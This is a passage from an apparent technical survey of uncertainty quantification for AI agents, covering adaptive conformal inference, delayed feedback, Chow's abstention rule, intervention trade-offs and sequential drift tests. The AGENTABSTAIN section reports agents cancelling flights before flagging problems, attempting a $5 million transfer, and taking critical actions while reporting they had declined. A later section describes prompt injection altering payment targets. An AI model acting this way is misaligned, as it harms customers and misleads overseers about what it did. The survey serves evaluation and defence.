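Regret bounds instead take into account how far each threshold was from the one needed. Once the right answer is known, software can find the needed threshold, which is the lowest one that would have included that answer. With a 90% target, the loss is 0.9 times the shortfall if the threshold was too low and 0.1 times the excess if it was too high. Regret is the total loss minus that of the best fixed threshold in hindsight. Suppose the needed threshold is always 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A fixed threshold of 0.5 has no loss, but using 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest gives an average loss of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.09 per case, or a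 regret of 90 after 1,000 cases.

With a suitable step size, ACI's regret grows only with the square root of the number of cases, which rules out returning full and empty sets in this way. Bhatnagar and colleagues also bound the regret over every stretch of a sequence, but their constants are so large that, in a sequence of 10,000 cases, the bound is higher than the worst possible regret for any stretch shorter than about 2,800 cases. They note that neither low regret nor the right coverage generally guarantees the other, so a method needs a separate proof of each.

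Developers can also measure whether the sets are useful. For an agent that chooses tools, the average set size and the share of full or empty sets would expose both examples above. The worst coverage in any 100 consecutive cases would reveal bad stretches that the overall average hides. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) reports this worst-stretch figure together with a score for numerical intervals. At a 90% target, the score is the interval's width plus, if the true value falls outside the interval, 20 times its distance from the nearest endpoint.

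### When outcomes arrive late

In its original form, ACI needs each outcome before the next prediction, and Gibbs and Candès named delayed outcomes as an open problem in 2021. Delays are normal for agents. Whether an agent picked the right tool at step 3 may become clear only at the end of a 50-step run, and a customer may dispute a refund weeks after the agent paid it.

El Halabi and Brandt analyze outcomes that always arrive a fixed number of steps late. With a delay of 20 steps, the outcome of step 1 determines the level for step 21, which determines the level for step 41, and so on. ACI splits into 20 separate sequences, each updated only from its own outcomes, and the bound becomes 20 times as large. After 1,000 steps it is 0.38, the same as after 50 steps without a delay.

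Updating a single threshold as soon as each outcome arrives gives a much better bound. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, show that the delay then adds to the bound instead of multiplying it. With scores between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.05, the bound after 1,000 steps is about 0.04. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) also makes one update per arriving outcome, and a delay of up to D rounds multiplies only the terms in its guarantee that contain the step size. Its experiments use a delay of one round, so its result for longer delays is purely theoretical.

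A single threshold can overshoot when outcomes arrive late. Suppose a tool change makes every set miss unless it contains all the tools. Without a delay, ACI with a level of 0.10 and a step size of 0.05 misses three times and then returns seven full sets. If outcomes arrive 20 steps late and all of them adjust one shared level, the agent misses 22 times before the sets become full. Most of those misses have not yet been counted by then, and as they arrive they push the level down to −0.89. It takes 178 hits to bring the level back to zero, so nearly 200 sets in a row contain every tool. A smaller step would reduce the overshoot but allow more misses before the sets become full.

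The effect of a delay also depends on how quickly conditions change. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by a memory length, the time it takes for the correlation between earlier and later prediction errors to fall to 37%. With a delay of ten steps, the correlation is 0.90 if the memory length is 100 steps, but 0.14 if it is five. In simulations where each error depended on the one before, this ratio predicted the quality of the intervals well. It predicted quality less well when only the size of the errors was predictable or when conditions jumped between a few states. The simulations used artificial errors and no real prediction model, so nobody yet knows what memory lengths are typical for agents.

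### When some outcomes never arrive

Checking a run takes a person's time, so a company might audit only one run in five. If it picks the runs at random, software can multiply each observed update by five and make no update for the other runs. This correction, called inverse probability weighting, moves the threshold on average as it would move if the company checked every run. An audited miss now changes the level by 0.225 instead of 0.045, so the sets vary more. Wang and Simeone extend earlier work on missing outcomes and give a bound on how far the expected error rate, averaged over the possible random choices of audits, can be from the target. In this example, the bound is 0.025 after 1,000 cases, but the actual rate in a given sequence may be further from the target.

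The correction works only if the audit probabilities are accurate. Customers complain about wrong refunds but seldom report correct ones. If the company treats complaints as random audits, the agent will seem to fail more often than it does, and the sets will grow needlessly. If auditors skip long runs to save time, the misses in those runs never affect the threshold.

Wang and Simeone's method handles outcomes that are both late and incomplete, for a company that can follow only a few unfinished cases at a time. In the simplest version, software selects new cases at random and, if there is room, follows each one until its outcome arrives. It gives each observed outcome extra weight to make up for the cases it didn't follow. Selecting cases more often produces more outcomes, but it also uses up the room, so the company misses the outcomes of selected cases that it can't fit in.

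For 10,000 cases with delays of up to 100 steps, a step size of 0.05 and scores between 0 and 1, the bound is about 0.16 with four places and 0.012 with unlimited places. The bound with four places is too loose for a 10% target, though Wang and Simeone report error rates close to the target in their experiments, which included 3,610 factual questions. The method requires a known maximum delay. It also assumes that a set containing every option does no harm, even though someone has to spend time choosing from it.

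Feedback can also depend on the set. If a person picks the right tool from the agent's list, the developer learns which tool was right, but if that tool isn't on the list, the person may report only that it is missing. Methods that move the threshold directly can still work with this feedback, because they require only whether the set missed. ACI also needs the right tool's score to update its percentiles. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) develops a method for this kind of feedback that allows any sequence of cases, whereas earlier ones assumed independent cases from an unchanging distribution.

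When the agent always hands certain requests to a person, nobody sees how it would have done on them, and weighting can't make up for the missing outcomes. The agent might become good at these requests after an update, but the threshold would still keep it from trying them. To find out, the developer can have the agent complete a random 5% of them in a test environment and count each result 20 times. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, avoid the problem by having an automatic check score every output, whether or not the operator releases it. They also consider long-run averages too weak for a single hospital or law firm, so they use an anytime guarantee instead.

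### Adjusting a decision instead of a set

An agent that has to decide whether to pay a refund has little use for a prediction set. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust the decision directly. A single number λ controls how bold the agent is, and the loss l_t, between 0 and 1, measures how badly each decision turned out. The rule is

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − l_t),

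where ε is the target for the average loss and η is the step size. Suppose λ is the largest refund that an agent may pay without approval. The limit starts at $200, the target is 2% wrong refunds, and the step size is $50. A wrong refund then lowers the limit by $49, and every other request raises it by $1.

The guarantee requires that enough caution eventually makes the agent safe. Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, who use the theory to steer robots around pedestrians, state the condition as follows. There must be a value λ_safe and a number of steps K such that, if λ stays at or below λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is no higher than the target. After T steps, with T at least K,

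average loss ≤ ε + (λ_1 − λ_safe + Kη) / (ηT).

A limit of $0 blocks every refund, so here λ_safe is 0 and K is 1. The bound is 12% after 50 requests and 2.5% after 1,000. It holds for any sequence of requests, but the condition fails if becoming more cautious no longer prevents errors. For example, an agent that has corrupted a customer database may keep causing errors for days after it stops acting.

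This average includes requests that the agent passes to a person, so it doesn't limit the selective risk. A threshold for abstaining therefore needs a separate target. An acceptable average can also include dangerous individual cases. In a demonstration by Lekeufack and colleagues, a robot adjusts how strongly it avoids pedestrians so that its average distance from them is at least two metres. It could meet that target and still pass some people at half a metre if it stayed far enough from others.

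### Forecasting agents' public scores

In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*, a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) applied ACI to 50 real agents. Every hour, they combined benchmark results, adoption figures, online comments and signs of project activity into one score for each agent, and they forecast its future values with 80% intervals. After a new release of the coding agent Windsurf, ACI widened the intervals by 35% within six hours, and they narrowed again over the next 48 hours. Fixed-width intervals lost coverage during this period. In normal periods, ACI's intervals were 8% wider than those of split conformal prediction.

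ACI thus reacted to a release as it should, but benchmark results made up only 35% of the score. The attention a release attracts can change the rest, so the wider intervals don't show that Windsurf had become more or less likely to complete a task. Gao and colleagues also saw the intervals widen on weekends and holidays, when fewer people post comments. To get a similar warning about task success, a developer would need the outcomes of the agent's own runs, with the delays and gaps described above.

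Gao and colleagues report that split conformal prediction covered an average of 80.4% of the scores across the 50 agents. They also report coverage of about 80% for the 35 stable agents and 64.6% for the 15 volatile ones. Those figures average to about 75% overall, so at least one of the reported numbers must be wrong or come from a different calculation. Separate thresholds for the two groups raised coverage for the volatile agents to 80.4%, with intervals 22% wider.

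## Deciding when the agent should abstain, ask or hand over

Suppose a wrong refund costs a company 10 units, counting lost money and staff time, and leaving the request to an employee costs 1. If an agent is right with probability p, acting costs 10 × (1 − p) on average. That is less than 1 only when p is above 90%, so the agent should act above 90% and abstain below it. In general, it should act when

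p > 1 − (cost of abstaining / cost of an error).

This is Chow's rule, published in 1970. As Lin and colleagues note, the threshold depends on the costs and not on the model.

The rule doesn't need perfect calibration. If an error costs 1 and abstaining costs 0.2, the developer only has to know whether p exceeds 80%, because 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. In the refund example, if drift turns a stated 99% into a true 95%, acting is still the right decision. But if drift turns a stated 92% into a true 70%, the agent keeps acting, and each of these decisions costs 3 on average instead of the expected 0.8, while abstaining would have cost 1.

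### Setting the threshold from past outcomes

A developer who doesn't trust the agent's stated confidence can choose a threshold by checking how past runs above it ended. Suppose 200 calibration runs had a confidence of at least 92%, and 6 of them failed. The observed selective risk is 3%, but the true rate may be higher. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the failure rate at which 6 or fewer failures in 200 runs would have only a 5% chance. Here it is 5.8%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 6%. A simpler bound, Hoeffding's, adds √(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 200)) to the observed rate and gives 11.7%. Both are valid, but Hoeffding's is much looser when failures are rare. Even with no failures, it takes 59 accepted runs to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

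These figures hold for a single threshold chosen in advance. Trying 20 thresholds and keeping the one that accepts the most runs favors thresholds whose estimates look good by chance. The same problem arises when choosing a policy cap. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) corrects for this with a confidence-interval method.

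1. Fix a list of K thresholds before looking at the outcomes.
2. For each threshold, count the accepted calibration cases and the errors among them.
3. Compute each upper bound with an error probability of δ/K instead of δ.
4. Use the threshold that accepts the most cases while keeping its bound at or below the target. If there is none, abstain on everything.

This is a Bonferroni correction, like dividing an error budget among steps. With δ = 5% and 20 thresholds, each bound gets an error probability of 0.25%, and the bound for 6 failures in 200 runs rises from 5.8% to about 8.1%. The result limits the error rate among accepted cases, whereas ToolChain-CRC limits the share of all runs that are both accepted and wrong.

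Developers should follow the theorem rather than the paper's pseudocode, which tries every calibration score as a threshold and uses the full δ each time. The proof also requires the cases to be independent draws, a stronger condition than exchangeability. If the 200 runs come from a few customers, they provide less information than the formula assumes.

### What a shift does to the threshold

In an early study of abstention under shift, *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a model on SQuAD questions and tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and an unfamiliar dataset. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions, so it abstained on too few of them. When it abstained based on a threshold on its own probabilities, it could answer 48% of the questions at 80% accuracy. A small separate model trained to predict errors raised this to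 54%, and to 56% when its training data included a third dataset. Ranking every correct answer above every wrong one would have allowed 75%. These figures use whichever threshold gives 80% accuracy on the test mixture, so they measure discrimination, or how well each method separates correct answers from wrong ones. They don't show whether a threshold chosen beforehand would still give the intended accuracy after the shift.

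Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested that directly on language models that choose from a fixed set of options, as in sorting support tickets. They estimate the risk of each decision with a simple learned score based on the model's top probability, its lead over the second choice, the number of options and similar signals. To set the threshold, they test candidates from the strictest to the most permissive and stop at the first whose upper bound exceeds the target. Each test can use the full error allowance of 10%, because an unsafe threshold can be chosen only if the first unsafe one passes. But if the strictest candidate fails by bad luck, the system answers nothing, which happened in one of their runs.

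The guarantee covers a known type of data if calibration and test cases are exchangeable. Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so they counted how often the selective risk exceeded a 10% target. They ran 27 tests on each of two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, using nine shifted test sets and three training runs.

| Rule | 0.6B: accepted | 0.6B: risk | 0.6B: tests over target | 4B: accepted | 4B: risk | 4B: tests over target |
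|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer if the conformal set has one option | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 |
| Top probability, tested threshold | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Learned score, tested threshold | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 |
| SHIFT-JEV score, stricter of two thresholds | 32.8% | 5.8% | 3 | 52.7% | 3.8% | 2 |

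Most of the improvement came from the learned score. The full system also estimates which known type of data an input resembles and uses that to choose a threshold, but this made little difference. The last rule calibrates one threshold on familiar data and another on two datasets that stand in for shifted data, then always applies the stricter one. It had the fewest failures, but Saeed and colleagues found it only after seeing the results and say that it needs confirmation.

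The average risks are somewhat too low, because a test in which the system answers nothing counts as zero risk. On the two hardest sets, which had 77 and 20 options, the systems abstained on almost everything. With the smaller model, they could hardly have kept risk low otherwise, since 30% to 60% of even its most confident 5% of answers were wrong. At a 5% target, the full system accepted 0% of shifted cases with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one, so its perfect record there is not evidence of reliability.

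The system failed differently when Saeed and colleagues removed the correct answer from the list. Every remaining choice was wrong, but the full system abstained on only about 40% of these cases with either model. The inputs looked familiar, so the system did not apply its stricter threshold. An agent would face the same problem if a supplier withdrew a tool it needed.

Unfamiliar inputs can be easy. Adding an input's distance from familiar data to the risk score made more tests exceed the target, because some distant datasets were easy and the model made many confident errors on some nearby ones. Kamath and colleagues had warned that abstaining on every unfamiliar question is too cautious, since models answer many of them correctly.

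Switching to the stricter threshold after a drift alarm usually helped, but not always enough. In simulated streams that moved to MMLU exam questions, the share with a risk above 10% fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model and from 100% to 84% for the larger one.

### Leaving the decision to the model

A developer could tell the model the penalty for errors and let it decide whether to answer, instead of applying a threshold from outside. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried this with ten models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ ranging from 0.1 to 100. The best rule is to answer when confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

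The models answered almost every question whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence did not change. Explicitly telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. When software applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence instead, every model scored better on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. On a scale adjusted for the penalty, Gemini 3 Flash rose from −0.52 to −0.17, and GPT-5-nano from −0.69 to just below zero.

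All ten scores were still negative, however, and a model that refused every question would have scored 0. Having software make the decision fixes the failure to act on confidence, but the threshold is still unreliable because the confidence figures it uses are inflated.

Training can teach a model to abstain. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with a threshold applied outside the model, with both answering the same share of questions. They used three models and three sets of factual questions. The training method, TruthRL, rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and treats abstention as neutral. It had the lower error rate but was no better at choosing what to decline: the original model would have been wrong on 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined, and on 84.6% of those declined by a threshold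 on how much repeated answers differ in meaning. TruthRL's advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models only for accuracy and then applied a threshold outside the model, which gave an error rate 1.5 points lower on average than TruthRL's. The threshold is also useful under drift because a developer can tighten it immediately, whereas TruthRL's acceptance rate barely moved even after retraining with different rewards. But the accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, so the developer has to refit the confidence estimator afterwards.

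### Agents that notice the problem too late

Unlike a model that only answers questions, an agent may discover halfway through a task that it shouldn't continue, after it has already changed something in the world. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should complete the first task in each pair. The second is identical except for one change that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or contradictory records, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right, and one that decides at random gets at most a quarter right.

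The table shows ten of the 17 models. The last column counts only pairs in which the model handled the first task correctly, which separates restraint from general ability.

| Model | Both tasks right | Abstained correctly, given first task right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 59.8% |
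| GLM-5 | 47.8% | 59.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 46.2% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.7% | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 42.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 40.9% |

Across all 17 models, agents correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed, but only 59.1% of those where they should have abstained. Models that were good at completing tasks were not necessarily good at abstaining. Newer Claude and Gemini models had improved mainly by abstaining better, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families had become better at completing tasks and worse at abstaining. Agents were not noticeably more careful when a task involved changing something. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information.

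In one task, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In about 2.6% of runs where they should have abstained, agents took the critical action and then reported that they had declined. GPT-5.1 did so in 10% of such runs on tasks that involved changing something. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated balance was too low.

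In 74% of the failures where the problem came to light during the run, the agent had seen the warning sign in a tool's output before it failed. Extra information would not have helped much in those cases. A confidence check at the end of the run would have come too late for the cancelled flight, so the check has to happen before the first irreversible action. Lin and colleagues describe a blunter safeguard called capability gating, which withholds whole classes of irreversible operations from the start according to their risk. It doesn't depend on an accurate confidence figure for each action.

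### Disagreement between runs

Running an agent several times on the same task and comparing its actions can help predict failure without using the model's internals or its stated confidence. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta ran each of four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions, for 8,000 runs in total. The models were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where their ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, but only 41% to 65% of the time where they followed four or more. The gap remained after Mehta controlled for question difficulty. Consistency predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78.

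One rule is to accept an answer only when three runs agree. This rule accepted an answer in 54% to 62% of cases, and 87% to 88% of the accepted answers were correct, 6 to 14 points above the accuracy of a single run. It did as well as a split conformal method and needed no calibration set.

Checking whether three runs agree means paying for all three, and the actions must be safe to repeat. An agent can safely look up articles three times, but it shouldn't pay a refund three times, so for many tasks the extra runs would have to take place in a copy of the system. Comparing runs also can't reveal an error that every run makes, such as following a booking procedure that the airline has since changed.

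### When intervening helps

In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, agents' uncertainty grew about equally in good and bad runs, so it did little to show which runs were likely to fail. But even when a monitor can tell that a run is likely to fail, interrupting the agent may make things worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict failure, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted a failure, software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its context. Even the best of four variants lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate on HotpotQA from 64.0% to 38.5%. For GLM-4.7, the best variant made no difference.

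The effect depends on three rates. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of successful tasks that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive only if p > d / (r + d). In a pilot on ALFWorld's household tasks, Qwen3-8B had r ≈ 12% and d ≈ 56%, so intervention should help only if the agent fails in more than 82% of tasks. It failed in about 89%, and in the full test of 202 tasks the warnings raised its success rate by 2.8 points. With the same r and d but a failure rate of 50%, the formula gives a loss of 22 points.

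Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of about 50 tasks, run with and without the intervention, before deploying it. The estimates are rough, since an agent that succeeds on 11% of tasks provides only five or six successes that the intervention could spoil. Two runs of the same task can also end differently by chance, so r and d partly measure randomness, although the net change is still a fair estimate of the benefit. The pilot needs repeating after the agent is updated, because an intervention that used to help may start to do harm if the new version fails less often.

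Other work tries to make the decision for each run. *When to Intervene?* (2026) predicts whether the agent will recover from a particular error if left alone. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) judges 14 uncertainty estimators by how much they help decide whether, where and how to steer an agent, and finds that the best step to intervene at may not be the one with the error. Waiting may also be better. *Last Step Matters* found that letting the agent finish and restarting if its final confidence was low worked better than pausing to replan whenever confidence dropped. Restarting is possible only if the first attempt left nothing that needs undoing.

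Lin and colleagues put the general point in terms of intervention advantage, which is the expected value of intervening now minus the expected value of letting the agent continue. For example, two runs might each have a 30% chance that the next action is a mistake. The mistake would be opening the wrong file in the first run, a loss of 1, and emailing a contract to the wrong person in the second, a loss of 50. Asking someone would always catch the mistake, but the interruption is itself a loss of 2. The expected loss from continuing is 0.3 in the first run and 15 in the second, so asking is worthwhile only in the second. Once the email has been sent, asking whether the address was right can't prevent the mistake, even though the run is as likely to have failed as before.

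A single confidence threshold can't distinguish these cases. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses one fixed threshold per task and acknowledges that this applies the same risk tolerance to a search as to a final answer. Setting a separate threshold for each type of action, based on its costs, would help. In the example, Chow's rule gives a threshold of 96% for sending the email and none for opening the file, since asking costs more than the mistake. But even separate thresholds don't account for whether there is still time for an intervention to work.

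### Asking, searching, handing over or stopping

When the agent shouldn't simply continue, what it should do instead depends on what information it is missing. If a customer writes "move my flight to Friday" and could mean either of two Fridays, the agent should ask, because only the customer knows which one they meant. If the agent doesn't know whether the fare allows changes, it should look that up, because the customer may not know either.

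In one method that Lin and colleagues describe, the agent picks the question expected to most reduce its uncertainty about the user's intent, and asks it only if the reduction is worth the interruption. Four equally likely seats give 2 bits of uncertainty and two equally likely dates give only 1, so an agent that only counts bits would ask about the seat, even though a wrong date is a far worse mistake. The developer should therefore define intent so that the calculation includes only differences that matter to the decision.

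Handing a case over makes sense when the reviewer is likely to do better. In the refund example, where a mistake costs 10, an agent that is 70% likely to be right has an expected cost of 3 if it acts. Handing over to a reviewer who is right 95% of the time and costs 1 per case has an expected cost of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. If the records are so poor that agent and reviewer would each be right 60% of the time, acting costs 4 and handing over costs 5. The agent is less certain in this second case, but the reviewer is no more accurate. Refusing the request is then the best choice if it costs less than 4.

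Handing over also works best early. Lin and colleagues observe that it becomes less useful as the agent commits to actions that limit what anyone else can do. Stopping has drawbacks too, since half-finished work can be worse than none, and nobody learns whether the agent would have succeeded.

An error target doesn't limit how much work the agent passes to people. KnowNo's robot came close to its target while asking for help in 92% of trials. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) recommends measuring interruptions per unit of time, the number of questions, how often people ignore or reject them, and how long people take to return to what they were doing. It also recommends reporting the severity of errors as well as their number, and the risk and acceptance rate at every threshold, not only the best one.

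If a company gets 2,000 requests a day and its agent accepts 85% of them, reviewers must handle the other 300. At four minutes each, that takes 20 hours. If drift lowers the acceptance rate to 60%, the reviewers have 800 requests and 53 hours of work. The cost per abstention in Chow's rule then rises above 1 as the queue grows. If it doubles, the refund threshold drops from 90% to 80%, and the agent should act on more doubtful cases just when its confidence has become less reliable. The company can avoid this only by having spare reviewers or letting some requests wait.

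### Separate limits for dangerous actions

An agent can meet an overall error limit while its most dangerous actions go wrong far more often. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, study this problem for attacks in which text hidden in an email or web page changes what an agent does. Such text may legitimately influence the body of a reply, but it should never determine which account receives a payment. They assess each argument of a tool call separately, group the arguments by role, such as content, target or credential, and count a violation when hidden text has changed an argument and the software lets the changed argument through.

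An overall limit of α on the violation rate guarantees only that a role making up a share p of all arguments has a violation rate of at most α / p, since all the violations could fall in that role. Targets, such as recipients and accounts, made up about 12% of arguments in the tests, so a 1% overall limit allows a violation rate of about 8% for targets. On one benchmark with a 10% overall limit, the overall violation rate was only 2.9%, even though every attacked target got through.

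Rahman and colleagues instead give each role its own limit and threshold. With a 1% limit for targets, violations stayed between 0.0% and 0.3% for all six models. However, these figures come from a diagnostic score computed from the attacker's intended text, which a deployed system couldn't access. The method also allowed much less useful work than most single-threshold alternatives.

Each role needs its own calibration data, with at least 99 examples for a 1% limit. The calibration sets had between 145 and 531 targets but at most 22 credentials, so the lowest limit they could support for credentials averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. Rahman and colleagues pool such rare roles with other high-risk ones, which brings back a milder form of the original problem. A company could instead require a person to approve every use of a credential. That rule needs no calibration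 data and still applies after a shift, whereas the statistical limits hold only after recalibration.

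## Monitoring error rates and withdrawing a guarantee that no longer holds

A developer can recalibrate after a shift only if someone notices it. Developers can watch for shifts by continually auditing a sample of runs and raising an alarm when the error rate looks too high. But the stated false-alarm rate of an ordinary statistical test applies only to a single look at the data.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

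If a developer tests each week's runs for a rise in the error rate, each test might have a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even if the error rate never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. False alarms build up more slowly if each test pools all the data so far, because it shares most of its data with the test before. But an ordinary test is still certain to raise a false alarm if it is repeated for long enough.

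*Who Drifted* (2026) measured false alarms in pipelines where one model grades another's output and the grader itself may change. The industry standard, according to the paper, is to repeat a test after every observation with no correction. That test raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. Some of its apparent successes were also false alarms, because it fired before the change in 16 of 60 streams from one dataset and 10 of 60 from the other.

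A developer could divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among all the planned checks. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that this makes the test much weaker, because the correction doesn't account for how much data the checks share.

### Betting against the old error rate

Sequential tests let a developer check an agent's error rate as often as they like. One such test works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the error rate has risen above 5%. Each labelled run doubles the gambler's money if the agent failed and multiplies it by 0.947 if the agent succeeded. If the error rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 1, so the gambler can expect no gain. The money tends to shrink at a lower error rate and grow at 10%.

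Statisticians call the gambler's money a test supermartingale. It starts at 1, never becomes negative, and isn't expected to grow if the claim being tested (here, that the error rate is at most 5%) is true. The term "e-process" is slightly broader and covers any non-negative score whose average is at most 1 under that claim, no matter when one stops. Papers often use the two terms interchangeably.

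By Ville's inequality, if the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. To see why, suppose many gamblers start with $1 and each stops on reaching $20. Stopping can't make a fair or losing game profitable, so they still have at most $1 each on average. If more than 1 in 20 had $20, the average would be above $1. So if the claim is true, an alarm set at $20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off, however often the developer checks. To keep the chance of a false alarm to at most δ, the developer sets the alarm at 1/δ dollars.

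Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use the general form

M_t = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) × (1 + λ₂(z₂ − ε)) × … × (1 + λ_t(z_t − ε)),

where z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, ε is the error limit and λ is the size of the bet. Each bet may depend only on earlier outcomes. With ε = 0.05 and λ = 1.05, the multipliers are the ones above. The runs don't have to be independent, as long as the chance of failure given everything seen so far never exceeds the limit.

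### How long an alarm takes

If the error rate rises from 5% to 10%, the logarithm of the gambler's money grows on average by

0.1 × ln 2 + 0.9 × ln 0.947 = 0.0207

per labelled run. It has to reach ln 20, which is about 3, so the alarm takes about 145 labelled runs. If the developer audits one run in twenty, that means about 2,900 runs. By then the agent will have failed about 290 times, and the audits will have found only about 15 of those failures.

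Small rises in the error rate take much longer to detect than large ones. A test tuned for a jump to 20% needs about 21 labelled runs, while one tuned for a rise to 6% needs about 3,000. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proves that the expected delay of a different test also shrinks as the increase in loss grows.

These figures assume that the test starts when the error rate rises. If the agent first completes 1,000 labelled runs at the old rate, the gambler's $1 typically shrinks to less than a millionth of a dollar, and after the rate rises it takes about 950 more labelled runs to reach $20. Timans and colleagues derive the same pattern for the general case. They can shorten the delay by using only recent outcomes, but this makes false alarms more likely when those outcomes are misleading.

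The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure instead starts a new gambler with $1 at every run and adds up all their money. If it raises an alarm when the total reaches $20,000, the average delay in this example is at most about 480 labelled runs, however late the change comes. Its guarantee is weaker because false alarms will happen eventually, although the average wait for one is at least 20,000 labelled runs.

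### Harmless changes and harmful ones

All these tests need outcomes, which are hard to obtain, so developers often monitor inputs instead. But inputs can change without making the agent worse, and if a tool changes, errors can rise while the inputs stay the same. How large a change looks is also a poor predictor of the harm it does. When Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits, shifting the digits sideways looked the least serious but harmed the classifier most.

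Measures of output quality can mislead too. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports experiments in which accuracy dropped within the first 20 turns of a conversation, but measures of coherence and stability did not. The model's replies became more alike, and each still made sense. An alarm based on those measures would have missed the failure.

Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test for a harmful rise in the error rate itself. They compute an upper bound on the old rate from a labelled sample, and a lower bound, valid at every moment, on the new rate. An alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance, which the developer sets to ignore small changes.

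This caution makes the test slower than the simple bet. With 50 failures in 1,000 old runs, the upper bound on the old error rate is about 6.5%, so with a tolerance of two percentage points, the lower bound on the new rate has to exceed 8.5% to trigger the alarm. If the true rate is now 10%, reaching that threshold takes more than 1,500 labelled runs even with an ordinary bound, which is valid for only a single check, and more with a bound that stays valid under continuous monitoring. The test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so if conditions keep drifting, a long period of low error rates also delays the alarm.

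*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines a test on inputs with a test on outcomes. For each new case, software finds the share of scores at least as high as the new case's score. If old and new cases are exchangeable, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. When the model gets worse, small shares become more common, and a gambler whose money is multiplied by 1.5 minus the share after each case can profit. A share of 0.02 multiplies the money by 1.48, and a share of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.

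The test on inputs does this with scores that measure how unusual each input is. Once it detects a change, the test on outcomes starts to weight old cases by estimated likelihood ratios. If the weights fully correct for the new inputs, the weighted shares are again spread evenly and no alarm follows. The combination suggests a diagnosis:

| Test on inputs | Test on outcomes | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
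| Quiet | Quiet | No change detected |
| Alarm | Quiet | Inputs changed, and reweighting is enough |
| Alarm | Alarm | Inputs changed too much for reweighting |
| Quiet | Alarm | The relation between inputs and outcomes changed |

The third diagnosis can be wrong. If an airline changes its seat rule in the same week that a new group of customers arrives, both tests will raise an alarm, and the developer may blame the customers alone.

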